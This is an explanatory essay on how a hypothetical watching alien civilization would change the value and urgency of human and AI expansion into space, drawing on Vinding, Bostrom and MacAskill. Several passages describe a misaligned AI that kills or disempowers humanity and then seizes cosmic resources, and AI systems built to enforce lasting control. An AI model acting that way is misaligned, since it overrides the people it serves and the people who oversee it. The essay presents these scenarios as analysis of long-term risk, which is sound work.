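# How a watching alien presence would change the strategy of human and AI expansion into space

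## What a watching alien presence would be

A watching alien presence is a hypothetical advanced civilization from elsewhere, or machines it built, already in or near the solar system and observing Earth. We call them watchers. The philosopher Magnus Vinding calls them "near aliens" in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*

A watching alien presence would matter for strategy because most thinking about expansion into space, by people or by AI systems acting for them, treats the reachable universe as empty. On that assumption, whoever controls the most advanced AI on Earth decides what becomes of everything within reach. If somebody older got here first, that is probably false. People can ask what they should do differently if watchers exist without believing in them, just as an engineer can design for a flood that will probably never come.

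### From Fermi's question to the zoo

The subject grew out of the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, and a civilization that began spreading hundreds of millions of years ago would have had plenty of time to reach Earth. Yet astronomers have listened for radio beacons since 1960 and found none. One group of proposed answers is that other civilizations exist but hide, either from everyone or only from us.

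The Harvard astrophysicist John A. Ball gave the best-known version of that answer in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that its failure to interact with us makes sense if "they have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo". He also suggested a darker variant in which Earth is a laboratory.

In later "interdict" versions of the zoo hypothesis, older civilizations agree to leave young planets alone and keep outsiders away from them. This works only if every civilization follows the rule and someone enforces it. A contributor quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024), a post on a blog about interstellar flight, pointed out that you cannot exclude other civilizations from a region without telling them. Firing on their ships is a poor way to tell them, and they may fire back. The blogger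 still favours the zoo hypothesis, but only for a galaxy in which the chance of other intelligent species in our neighbourhood is "vanishingly small".

Both problems shrink if a single power reached this region before anyone else. It has nobody to reach an agreement with and few intruders to shoot at. (Writers on quiet expansion, the strategy of spreading widely without visible traces while stopping rivals, have this case in mind.)

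Robert Freitas questioned the premise of Fermi's puzzle, that aliens are not here. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* (1983), he objected that nobody had looked well enough to know, so their supposed absence could not show that they do not exist. His companion paper, *The Search for Extraterrestrial Artifacts (SETA)* (1983), set out what he called the Artifact Hypothesis, that an advanced civilization has been exploring the galaxy over a long period by sending physical objects. He proposed looking for these objects in the solar system with telescopes, radar, infrared instruments and probes. His hypothesis assumes much less than Ball's, since it requires one successful exploration programme rather than restraint by a whole population of civilizations.

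### What the watchers could be, and how old

Aliens in their original biological bodies are the least likely watchers. Vinding argues that any civilization able to visit Earth would probably be millions of years ahead of us and would hardly have kept those bodies for that long. He uses "civilization" broadly enough to include a scattered web of advanced probes. The visitor could also be a single machine intelligence or the local outpost of something much larger. *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (Lane, 2025), published in a philosophy of science journal, allows for a civilization that consists of one extremely long-lived individual.

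The form of the presence matters less to people on Earth than it might seem. An outpost 1,000 light years from home would wait at least 2,000 years for an answer to a question, so on a human timescale, whatever is here makes its decisions alone. It may be following instructions from makers who have since died out.

A watching presence also need not be large. Vinding speculates, from published work on the physical limits of computation, that near aliens might fit more than Earth's present effective computing power into an orb one metre across. So the lack of big ships in the sky is only weak evidence against such a presence.

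A watching civilization would probably be much older than ours. Lane cites an estimate that the median potentially habitable planet in the galaxy is about 2 billion years older than Earth. Statistical simulations described by Universe Today suggest that the galaxy's first civilizations preceded later ones by roughly a geological epoch. If another civilization was equally likely to arise at any moment in the past 100 million years, the chance that it arose within the past 10,000, roughly the span of human civilization, is 1 in 10,000. Visitors at about our own level would be a remarkable coincidence, and they would have had no time to travel far. Nielsen (2015) calculates in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* that our whole civilized history would be 1 percent of the lifetime of a million-year-old culture.

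An older alien presence would not necessarily be more powerful. An old probe may have only the technology it was launched with. More importantly, technology may have a limit. Vinding thinks watchers' probes would be far more powerful than any self-improving AI built on Earth, because the AI's knowledge would be millions of years behind theirs. That follows only if technology keeps improving over those millions of years. If the useful discoveries run out after a few thousand years, a fast-improving AI might close much of the gap, although it would still face an opponent that had been in place for a very long time.

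### Why watch, and why stay hidden

Vinding's preferred explanation for why aliens would watch us is that they want information. Planets that produce complex life may be rare, so an observer could learn a lot from each one about how such histories usually go. A civilization that expects to meet other expanding civilizations one day, perhaps across several galaxies, would want to know in advance how they tend to behave. It could simulate them, but its simulations would be better if it could check them against real cases, including species that never built a civilization but might have done so under slightly different conditions.

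He gives a further reason, to learn how to deal with us before we become a threat, but plays it down because watchers whose overriding aim was to remove the threat would presumably have done so long ago. Lane disagrees on this point. He starts from two goals that nearly any rational agent would share, self-preservation and acquiring resources, and derives a civilization that collects information about inhabited planets while concealing itself, and that eliminates potential rivals before they become imminently dangerous. On Lane's account, a vastly stronger party loses little by waiting, and a rival that is still harmless is worth studying.

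The information motive also explains why watchers would stay out of sight. Social scientists and animal researchers know that if they interfere with their subjects, they end up recording the effects of that interference. Vinding assigns a probability of roughly 75 percent to "no clear visibility" if watchers are here to gather information. The remaining probability allows for open experiments, and even mostly hidden watchers might occasionally provoke a reaction on purpose.

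The usual objection is that nobody would cross interstellar space only to hide. Lane quotes several versions, including Isaac Asimov's remark that creatures who wanted to make contact would make contact. He replies that the objectors picture crews in heavy ships, making an expensive trip because of us. That picture doesn't apply to a small automated probe that arrived before there were any humans.

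This answers the objection about cost. A worse objection is that a motive that accounts for seeing nothing is very hard to test, since it is compatible with practically any quiet sky. There is also no obvious reason why information should be the dominant motive. In an online poll by the economist Robin Hanson, over 65 percent of 1,243 respondents picked the study of life on Earth as most likely to be the strongest motive for alien visits, but the poll measures what humans find natural. Vinding himself gives this motive more credence than any other single one, but possibly less than half.

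### Observers, enforcers and governing powers

For human plans, what watchers would do matters more than what they are.

Observers never act, whatever happens on Earth. Ball's zookeepers come close to this, at least in how they treat the animals. If all watchers were observers, humans and their machines could expand exactly as they would in an empty universe.

Enforcers watch until somebody crosses a line, and then they act. Lane's watchers are enforcers who would act before humanity became dangerous to them. Others might act if we launched self-replicating probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves at each star they reach) or lost control of a powerful AI. Observers who only want information could also become enforcers. Vinding notes that they might step in to stop us destroying ourselves, since they would learn more about future expanding civilizations if humanity survived.

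Governing powers would want a continuing relationship. They might set terms, bargain, or gradually absorb humanity. One explanation Hanson has proposed for aliens who are here but hard to see is that they are slowly bringing humanity to submit. Vinding suggests that aliens could both study and assimilate humanity, keeping Earth as a kind of living library.

Silence is consistent with all of these. An enforcer looks just like an observer if nobody has reached its threshold, and a governing power may not have begun to govern. But humans have detonated nuclear weapons and sent spacecraft out of the solar system without any visible response, so an enforcer with a low threshold for either would have shown itself by now, unless it acted too subtly for anyone to notice.

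### How likely it is

Vinding is one of the few people to estimate the probability that an advanced alien civilization is here, though he calls his numbers loose. He gives a 10 percent chance that at least one advanced civilization exists that could have reached Earth by now, and a 10 percent chance that it is here if it exists. Multiplying these gives a prior of 1 percent, before considering any observations.

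He then asks how well the evidence fits. Suppose first that nobody has seen anything truly unusual. He puts the chance of that at 0.10 if watchers are here and 0.98 if they are not:

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.001 / 0.9712 ≈ 0.1 percent.

Now suppose people have occasionally seen truly unusual objects. The likelihoods become 0.30 with watchers and 0.015 without, the latter covering things like secret human aircraft:

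(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.015) = 0.003 / 0.01785 ≈ 17 percent.

Many people would start with a prior far below 1 percent, because astronomers see no sign of advanced civilizations and several steps on the way to intelligent life seem to have happened only once on Earth. Vinding answers that life in our galaxy might share a common origin, which would make neighbours likelier than the lack of visible civilizations suggests. He adds that a step may happen only once because the first species to take it crowds out the rest. Both ideas have little direct evidence behind them, and he accepts that priors a few orders of magnitude below his are defensible.

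Of the two suppositions, Vinding leans towards the one involving unusual objects, citing the Nimitz incident, a well-known sighting by US Navy personnel. Official US findings weigh against this view. They come from the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates what the government calls unidentified anomalous phenomena. Its latest annual review, the *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, came out in July 2026 and covers the year to 30 May 2025. The office received 319 reports and resolved 114, all as ordinary things such as balloons, birds, satellites or drones. It archived 191 for lack of data and selected nine for further analysis. A few narrative reports near sensitive sites suggested performance beyond known technology, but none came with technical data. AARO also found no evidence that the government or any private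 body has ever captured material from such an object.

AARO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2024) states that the office had discovered no evidence of extraterrestrial beings, activity or technology. Nothing since has overturned that. The Pentagon has been publishing declassified files in batches since May 2026, and Brown (2026), in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*, explains that "unresolved" in these files means investigators could not determine what somebody saw, often because the data were too thin. CBS News (2026) reports that the 20 November batch includes a contractor's plans for an underground vault to hold "exotic material or tissue" that the contractor was seeking. The plans do not show that it obtained any. The official record is also incomplete. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Laslo (2026), in *AARO public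 UFO reporting tool "should go live soon"*, on 18 November that the office still had not delivered its second historical report.

A cautious reader might conclude that we cannot tell Vinding's two cases apart from the record, and that we know only that watchers are not plainly visible. Adding his likelihoods for the two cases then gives 0.40 with watchers and 0.995 without, which lowers a 1 percent prior to about 0.4 percent. The table repeats the three calculations for lower priors.

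| Prior | Nothing unusual seen | Record cannot tell | Truly unusual objects seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 0.02% |

Unless someone verifies a truly unusual object, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. It changes by a factor of four between the two middle columns and by a factor of a thousand between the top and bottom rows.

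## Why expansion looks urgent if the universe is empty

Most of those probabilities are well under 1 percent, so it is natural to plan as if nobody else is nearby. On that assumption, settling space looks like humanity's largest opportunity, because nearly all the matter and energy that people or their machines could ever use lies beyond Earth. Writers on the long-term future use the term "cosmic endowment" for everything that a civilization starting here could reach and use. The classic account of its worth is *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003).

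### Counting the lives

Stars are pouring out energy that nobody uses and nobody can get back, and an advanced civilization could have supported people with it. Bostrom calls this lost value astronomical waste. He estimates it for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which he says holds roughly 10¹³ stars.

His cautious estimate allows only for biological people. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ of them (ten billion, somewhat more than Earth has now), the supercluster could hold 10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people at a time. A life of a century lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay costs

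10²³ / (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives,

which is over ten trillion.

The bolder estimate assumes simulated people instead of biological ones. Bostrom cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, and he thinks simulating its surroundings would add little. One star could then run 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. Each century of delay would therefore lose 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. This estimate fails if simulated people would have no experiences, but the biological one would still hold.

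Bostrom later looked beyond the supercluster. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted on the forum LessWrong as *How big is the cosmic endowment*, he considers self-replicating probes that travel at 50 or 99 percent of the speed of light. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, even the fastest probes could never reach the most distant galaxies. He multiplies the number of reachable stars by the computing power each could supply and by the time a typical star keeps shining. The result is at least 10⁵⁸ human lives, "assuming that the observable universe is void of extraterrestrial civilizations".

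A commenter on the reprint objected that Bostrom counts human-like individuals, while future digital beings might be nearly immortal or form swarms in which the individual is not what matters. This is a fair criticism of the order of magnitude of his estimates, but his argument requires only that the numbers be huge.

The moral premises matter more. The argument applies most obviously to utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Bostrom argues that the loss should also trouble anyone who thinks that each extra good life adds as much value as the ones before it, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. It is enough if both hold for a significant part of what matters. People who think that creating extra happy people does not make the world better can ignore the calculation.

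### Safety before speed

Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, even if delay loses ten trillion lives per second. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause or prevent is a matter of years or decades. If the resources stayed usable for just one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the total, and so would a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of never settling space. Because galaxies last longer than that, Bostrom says that cutting the risk by one point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

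Bostrom advises utilitarians to minimize existential risk, the risk that something will wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. So if the universe is empty, it matters enormously that expansion happens but fairly little when it happens.

He gives a different answer for those who care mainly about people already alive. If none of these people will live to enjoy the wider universe, extinction costs them an average of perhaps 40 years each, which puts it in the same range as poverty and disease. If some of them might live that long, they have a reason to want speed as well as safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom works this out for AI with a simple model. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field)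 and 1,400 years with the medicine it could provide. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent. Once he allows for safety research that makes a later launch safer, the best delay is usually still a single-digit number of years. He sets aliens aside in this paper, along with other considerations he calls "arcane". The case for haste over AI therefore comes from the interests of people alive today, and the size of the cosmic endowment argues for care.

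### How AI comes to settle the matter

A superintelligence could carry out the expansion itself, starting soon after people built it. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft could carry an AI and microscopic robots to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Capturing even a few minutes of the Sun's output would be a huge engineering project, but a superintelligence might manage it.

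A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject, could expand just as easily. MacAskill thinks an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization of its own. That civilization would use the stars for purposes no human chose, which is why Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers more than extinction.

MacAskill also argues that control could outlast any human regime. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Distance might then protect such a regime from outsiders. MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), think it plausible that whoever first took a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker, because aiming across light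 years is hard and the defender could put up dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources.

If all this is right, the future depends on the goals of the first superintelligence to expand. Applied to AI, Bostrom's estimate would justify waiting ten million years to lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Hardly anyone would wait that long, if only because other dangers would accumulate in the meantime, but the estimate explains why people who accept his argument care so much about getting AI right the first time.

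### What an older neighbour would change

The reasoning depends on four assumptions about the rest of the universe, and different kinds of watchers would break different ones.

Bostrom assumes that the resources are unclaimed. In a footnote to the 2003 article, he concedes that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that others won't have settled much of it before we arrive. Commenters on the later passage raised the same worry, and one suggested dividing the total by 1,000 "or something". That would still leave 10⁵⁵ lives, so distant rivals barely weaken the argument. Watchers in the solar system are a bigger problem, because a civilization that reached Earth could presumably reach the nearest stars too, and any claim it made would begin where ours would. Unused stars are little evidence that they are unclaimed, since a power that practised quiet expansion might leave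 them that way. Still, a civilization can send a probe to a place without claiming it, and one that wanted only information might have no use for the stars.

The case for urgency also assumes that no one will stop us. A few minutes of sunlight is enough energy to settle the galaxy only if nobody intercepts the probes. The defender's advantage would favour older neighbours if they already held the nearby systems, and it would hardly help us against something already inside our own system. Only enforcers and governing powers would make this assumption false.

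A proposal for human colonies suggests why an older alien civilization might want to enforce rules in our solar system. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a single rogue star system could race to grab resources, create suffering on a vast scale, or even destroy the universe if physics allows it. News of a crime in another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive, so punishment afterwards would be useless. The paper proposes putting a superintelligent guard on every probe that leaves the solar system. The guard would stay more powerful than the colony it travelled with, and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. The paper mentions aliens only as something the colonies might need to defend against, but an alien civilization that reasoned the same way a million years ago would have wanted guards in systems like ours.

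Calling unused resources "waste" also assumes that nobody else will use them, which is doubtful even without watchers. MacAskill thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens will one day settle our part of the cosmos at around 50 percent. Together, these estimates leave about one chance in four that the region stays empty. This fits his illustration that preventing human extinction might be worth 75 percent less than it first appears, if the replacements would be as good as us. Watchers who could settle the region and meant to do so eventually would further reduce the difference human expansion makes compared with what would have happened anyway, but watchers who never settle anything would not.

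Finally, control won on Earth has to last. *Until the stars burn out*, a LessWrong post on how long an AI-enforced order might survive, raises a doubt that applies even without aliens. If the average chance of the order ending in any given year is *k*, its expected lifetime is about 1/*k* years. A one-in-a-million chance each year gives an expected lifetime of a million years, a thousandth of a billion. MacAskill offers a partial answer. He argues that a technologically mature society would face few surprises and could correct its own errors, so *k* might be very small. He also suggests that one group's dominance over the world could remove interference by outsiders, which can upset rulers' plans. That works when the outsiders are other countries, but a world government would not dominate alien watchers, and a single intervention by an enforcer could end an order otherwise built to last for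 ever.

Someone who doubts all four assumptions might still act as though they held, because far more would be at stake if they did.

### Whether survival is enough

Bostrom later turned his advice into a rule of thumb called Maxipok: when pursuing the impartial good, maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this is the wrong rule even for people who care above all about the long-term future. They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Write *b* for the status quo and *x* for the action. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth about zero, the action adds

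(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The part before the plus sign is the gain from making survival more likely, and the rest is the gain from making the surviving future better. In one of their examples, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5 percent worse. If *K*_b is 100, the government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 from safety and loses 1 × 5 = 5 in quality. Maxipok recommends the government even though it leaves the world worse off by 4.

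They argue that an exclusive focus on existential risk is justified only if futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and nothing we do can produce something in between. They call this condition Dichotomy. One defence of it is that any decent civilization will drift towards the best future. They reply that an immortal dictator might find out what is good and not care, or take steps never to find out. Another defence is that the best uses of resources are so much better than all others that only a future devoted to them has much value. They are agnostic about that, but point out that different groups might divide up space, with some using their share very well and others badly, which would put the total value somewhere in the middle.

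A more interesting defence, when thinking about aliens, is that value has a ceiling, so a happy society of modest size already achieves most of the value possible. The ceiling would have to be low enough that most futures in which we survive come near it, but high enough that today's world does not. Bad futures could still differ enormously in value, since suffering seems to have no matching floor. A ceiling also makes the value of what we do depend on who else exists. If alien civilizations have already made the universe's population vast, anything humans add is a small change. Even a curve that flattens out is nearly straight over a small stretch, so someone who believes in the ceiling would then act much like someone who adds up lives.

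MacAskill and Assadi think that lasting decisions about values, institutions and the division of resources are at least as likely this century as extinction. They suggest, among other things, a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring its resources, to leave time to decide how to share them. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their paper, complained that they had confused a strict rule with a useful heuristic. The commenter seems right, and the heuristic may well remain useful despite MacAskill and Assadi's objections.

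Dichotomy concerns the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, and with watchers present that difference could fall almost anywhere between nothing and everything. Humanity might survive and get half of the endowment, or a thousandth of it, depending on what an older civilisation allowed. Reducing extinction risk would then be only part of the task, and the terms humanity got from the watchers could matter as much.

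## What human survival and expansion are worth if others hold the region first

If an older civilization controlled the region, the value of a human future would depend on how much of it they let us have and what would happen to our part if we were gone. The argument that assumes an empty universe doesn't depend on either. Vinding has tried to work out what an older civilization's presence would change, and some of his conclusions are surprisingly ordinary.

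### A future mostly in other hands

Watchers would probably want to keep their lead in power over us, so he expects them to control most of what happens in this part of the universe. They would stop us from developing technology that could rival theirs, unless our ultimate aims had somehow come to match. He points out that this view would be proved false if humans built the best technology that physics allows and nobody interfered.

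On this view, helping people and animals in the near future becomes relatively more important. Curing a disease does as much good whether or not aliens are watching, while a plan to shape the next billion years loses most of its effect if someone else is going to shape them. Vinding claims only that priorities shift in this direction, and he thinks the overall shift may be quite modest because the long-term future is so large and so few people work on it.

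Human extinction would also matter less on a cosmic scale, whether human control would have been good or bad, since humanity would not have controlled much of the cosmos anyway. Our largest long-term effect might be a small influence on the watchers, because if they hold many galaxies, a slight change in their conduct could matter more than everything we do with our own territory. That change could also persist after humans went extinct, and most of our moral impact might come then.

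He thinks watchers would also remove one exotic danger, the collapse of empty space into a more stable state. Physicists have speculated that a violent enough event could trigger this collapse, which would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. He argues that a vastly powerful intelligence that has refrained from causing the collapse would hardly let anyone else run a real risk of it. That seems right for watchers who can notice a dangerous experiment in time and stop it, though a single ancient probe might be unable to do either. The argument doesn't apply to smaller disasters such as a nuclear war on Earth, which would do a galactic civilization very little harm beyond the loss of a research subject.

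Vinding, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020, decided in 2026 to leave it and study what unidentified phenomena and quiet expansion could imply for reducing suffering. He left partly to spare the center any damage to its reputation. In *I'm leaving the Center for Reducing Suffering to pursue independent research*, he says he thinks these possibilities shrink the effect we should expect to have, and so give us reason to focus somewhat more on local s-risks (risks of vast suffering within our own reach) and on moral catastrophes. He also connects the subject to the "leverage penalty", a discount that some people apply to any hypothesis on which we have extremely outsized influence over the future. Quiet alien expansion is one way the discount could turn out to be justified.

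All of this assumes that the watchers control the region, but they could be present without controlling it. If they only observed, they would leave the long-term future to us.

### Putting a number on survival

Set the value of the whole region under human control at 1, judged by our own values. Suppose the watchers allow us a share *f* of it. Suppose also that, if we died out, others would still realize a fraction *r* of the value we would have got from that share. Those others might be the watchers, different aliens, or some later species on Earth. Human survival then adds

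*f* × (1 − *r*).

If *f* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.3, survival is worth 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, less than a hundredth of its value in an empty region. The other 99 percent of the region doesn't count, because the watchers do the same with it whether we live or die. The table gives results for other values of *f* and *r*.

| Share allowed to humans | Nobody else would use it | Others would realize 30% of its value | Others would realize 90% of its value |
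|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz give a reason to expect that aliens would do worse with our share of space than we would. What we would value after long reflection probably depends on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to share those values. They admit that we can only guess whether aliens would be more or less compassionate than humans.

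So *r* could fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If others would fill our share with misery, *r* is negative, and an *r* of −0.5 raises the value of survival to 0.015. If they would use it better than we would, *r* is above 1 and, on this narrow accounting, our survival makes things slightly worse. A million-year-old civilization might well have learned something about how to live, but it might also have lasted so long because it never cared about anyone else.

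The two numbers affect decisions differently. Suppose one project cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point and another makes the human future 1 percent better if we survive. In an empty region, each is worth about 0.01. With watchers, the safety project is worth 0.01 × 0.007 = 0.00007 and the improvement project 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Our small share reduces both values by a factor of 100, which matters when we compare them with helping people today. The safety project loses a further 30 percent because others would make up part of the loss if we went extinct. Watchers who might use our share therefore strengthen MacAskill and Assadi's case for working on the quality of the future as well as its existence.

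A share of 1 percent is only an illustration, and for planning it is probably too pessimistic. Suppose we give a 10 percent chance to pure observers who would let us take everything and would never use any of it themselves. The expected value of survival, given that watchers exist, is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.007 ≈ 0.106,

which is fifteen times 0.007. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which Vinding is wrong about control. To bring the average down to something like 0.007, one would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that the watchers would restrict us, and nobody has an argument that strong.

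### Watchers who leave everything idle

If watchers hold the region but keep its stars unused, the example needs a different reading.

Nobody would use our share if we died out, so *r* is 0 and survival is worth the full 0.01, slightly more than with watchers who would step in and do something useful. If we may use 1 percent of the region, each second of our delay loses 3 × 10¹¹ potential lives, instead of the 3 × 10¹³ in Bostrom's cautious estimate. The other 99 percent of that loss would continue even if we expanded as fast as we could, so it gives us no reason to hurry. If the watchers allowed us nothing beyond the solar system, the case for hurrying to other stars would disappear.

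Human survival may be worth less if another species on Earth could later take our place, because watchers who would give humans 1 percent might give that species the same share. If the chance of such a successor is 50 percent, slightly below MacAskill's estimate, and it would use the share as well as we would, survival is worth 0.005 rather than 0.01.

Leaving the resources idle might also not be wasteful. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit is proportional to its temperature, and the universe is cooling, so a civilization that mainly wants to compute has a reason to wait. It would lose the starlight that escapes in the meantime, but that loss is small because a star turns less than 1 percent of its mass into light. Or the watchers might like wilderness and decide to keep the region as a park, even though we would consider it wasted.

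Idle watchers are also the ones we could gain the most by influencing. If they make no use of the 99 percent, persuading them to put one hundredth of the region to good use, or to let us do so, would be worth as much as human survival. A human strategist could therefore try to negotiate over the unused region, assuming there is anyone to negotiate with.

### Influencing a mind far beyond ours

A small influence on the watchers could do as much good as our survival. In the main example, others would realize 30 percent of the possible value on our share. If watchers do equally well on their own 99 percent, their use of it is worth 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297. Human survival is worth 0.007, about 2.4 percent of that, so our conduct would do as much good as our survival if it made the watchers' use of their territory 2.4 percent better. If they allowed us only 0.01 percent of the region, an improvement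 of about 0.02 percent would be enough.

Vinding suggests that we could influence even beings millions of years ahead of us through our behaviour rather than our arguments, because how we act is evidence about other civilizations they may meet one day. If we prepare to fight the watchers, they may expect slightly more conflict elsewhere, and if we show that we are willing to cooperate, they may expect slightly more cooperation.

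If the watchers have seen few young civilizations, our conduct could noticeably change their estimate of how the next one will behave. Suppose they have observed ten, five of which kept their agreements with a stronger party. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate frequencies from few cases, adds one imaginary case of each kind, so it puts the chance that the next civilization will keep its agreements at 6 in 12, or 50 percent. The estimate rises to 7 in 13, or 54 percent, if we keep ours and falls to 6 in 13, or 46 percent, if we break them. That eight-point difference could matter to somebody planning a meeting between galaxies. If the watchers had already observed a thousand civilizations, our conduct would make a difference of only about a tenth of a point.

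Our influence is greatest where watchers have little experience, which is also where they have the most reason to watch. Watchers who could learn nothing from us would be beyond this kind of influence, but they would be unlikely to come here to gather information. Vinding's proposal is therefore more coherent than it first appears, at least for watchers who came to learn. This reasoning gives it little support if the watchers are guards who came to enforce a rule.

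Vinding argues that even if watchers saw through an attempt to impress them, calculated good behaviour would still tell them something about the values and strategies of real agents in our position. I give this less weight than he does. Watchers who want to know how civilizations behave once they are strong learn little from one that behaves well because it is weak. In another essay, about probes our descendants might send out, Vinding suggests that the stage just before a civilization reaches its technological peak would be especially informative. Humans will be handing much of their power to AI systems around that stage, so their choices then might be the most revealing and the hardest to fake.

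Humans might also push the watchers' conduct in the wrong direction. Vinding notes that encouraging cooperation could be a mistake. If civilizations further away are much worse than our neighbours, it might be better for the neighbours to expect a fight with them and win it. If humans could shift the watchers' conduct by the full 2.4 percent but had only a 51 percent chance of shifting it the right way, the expected gain would be 0.007 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.00014, a fiftieth of the value of survival.

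Vinding's *Cosmic AI safety* (2024) asks people working on AI to consider its effects on civilizations elsewhere. One commenter thought that we inevitably influence such civilizations, if only very indirectly, but have no idea whether for better or worse, and doubted that we would ever find out. Vinding replied that it would be a strange coincidence if all the considerations balanced exactly. Unknown considerations would have to cancel the known ones, and we have no reason to expect that they do. The commenter answered that a person can decline to name a precise probability without claiming that it is 50 percent. The commenter is right, because someone whose estimate ranges from 45 to 55 percent can accept that the considerations don't balance exactly and still not know which way to push. Vinding's better point is that more research could narrow the range, which is an argument for research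 but not yet for any particular conduct.

He adds that a few altruists have very little influence over humanity's descendants either. Watchers might be better informed about what those altruists do, less stubborn, and able to pay attention to more things at once. Perhaps so, but the altruists at least know that humanity exists and how to address it.

This kind of influence doesn't depend on our survival. *Cosmic AI safety* mentions Robin Hanson's idea that even an extinct humanity could serve as a coordination point for expanding civilizations that had all observed us but not yet met each other, since they would have an example in common. Whether this did any good would depend on the example we had set.

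### One percent of a very large number

The human share is still large in absolute terms. *How big is the cosmic endowment* gives a figure of 10⁵⁸ lives, and one percent of that is 10⁵⁶. The 0.007 in our example is 7 × 10⁵⁵ lives that would not otherwise exist or would have gone less well.

The limits would have to be extremely tight before the numbers stopped being large. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry estimates separately a future confined to Earth, one bounded by the solar system, one bounded by the Milky Way and one bounded only by physics, multiplying how long each would last by the lives it would hold per century. The same method works for limits that watchers might impose:

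- Ten billion people on Earth for another 500 million years, living a century each, would make 5 × 10¹⁶ lives. That is about six million times the number of people alive today.
- If simulated people count and the Sun can power 10²⁵ of them at a time, as Bostrom's bolder estimate implies, five billion years of sunlight would support 5 × 10³² lives.

Even if we were banned from leaving the solar system, we could still have a future far greater than all of human history so far. But the ban would count as an almost complete loss in the calculation, because it would leave us one star out of trillions.

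A smaller long-term future gives only limited support for near-term priorities. Someone who simply adds up lives will still find the future enormous after learning that it is a hundred times smaller than they thought. A one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of losing 7 × 10⁵⁵ lives still saves 7 × 10⁴⁶ lives in expectation. For this person, watchers mostly change the ranking of long-term projects. Vinding's argument for shifting towards the near term is more persuasive to people who already distrust such sums, or who think the watchers have settled the long-term future. If they have, we might be allowed a large share of the region and still have close to zero effect on its value.

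### The people who are alive now

Extinction would kill about eight billion people. At Bostrom's rough average of 40 lost years each, that is 320 billion years of life, whether the galaxy is empty, full or guarded. The claim that extinction "matters less" because of aliens is about the cosmic total, not the loss to each victim. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also note that a catastrophe killing hundreds of millions is far more likely than one that kills everybody, and that efforts to prevent extinction often reduce the risk of these smaller catastrophes too.

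A misaligned AI that killed everybody would be exactly as bad for its victims as a plague, but the long-run effects could differ if aliens could take our place. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance*, a discussion among people interested in existential risk, starts from the observation that a plague would leave the region open to aliens, while a rogue AI would probably want to keep it. The post suggests that aliens might well value things like fun and learning, since these evolved because they were useful.

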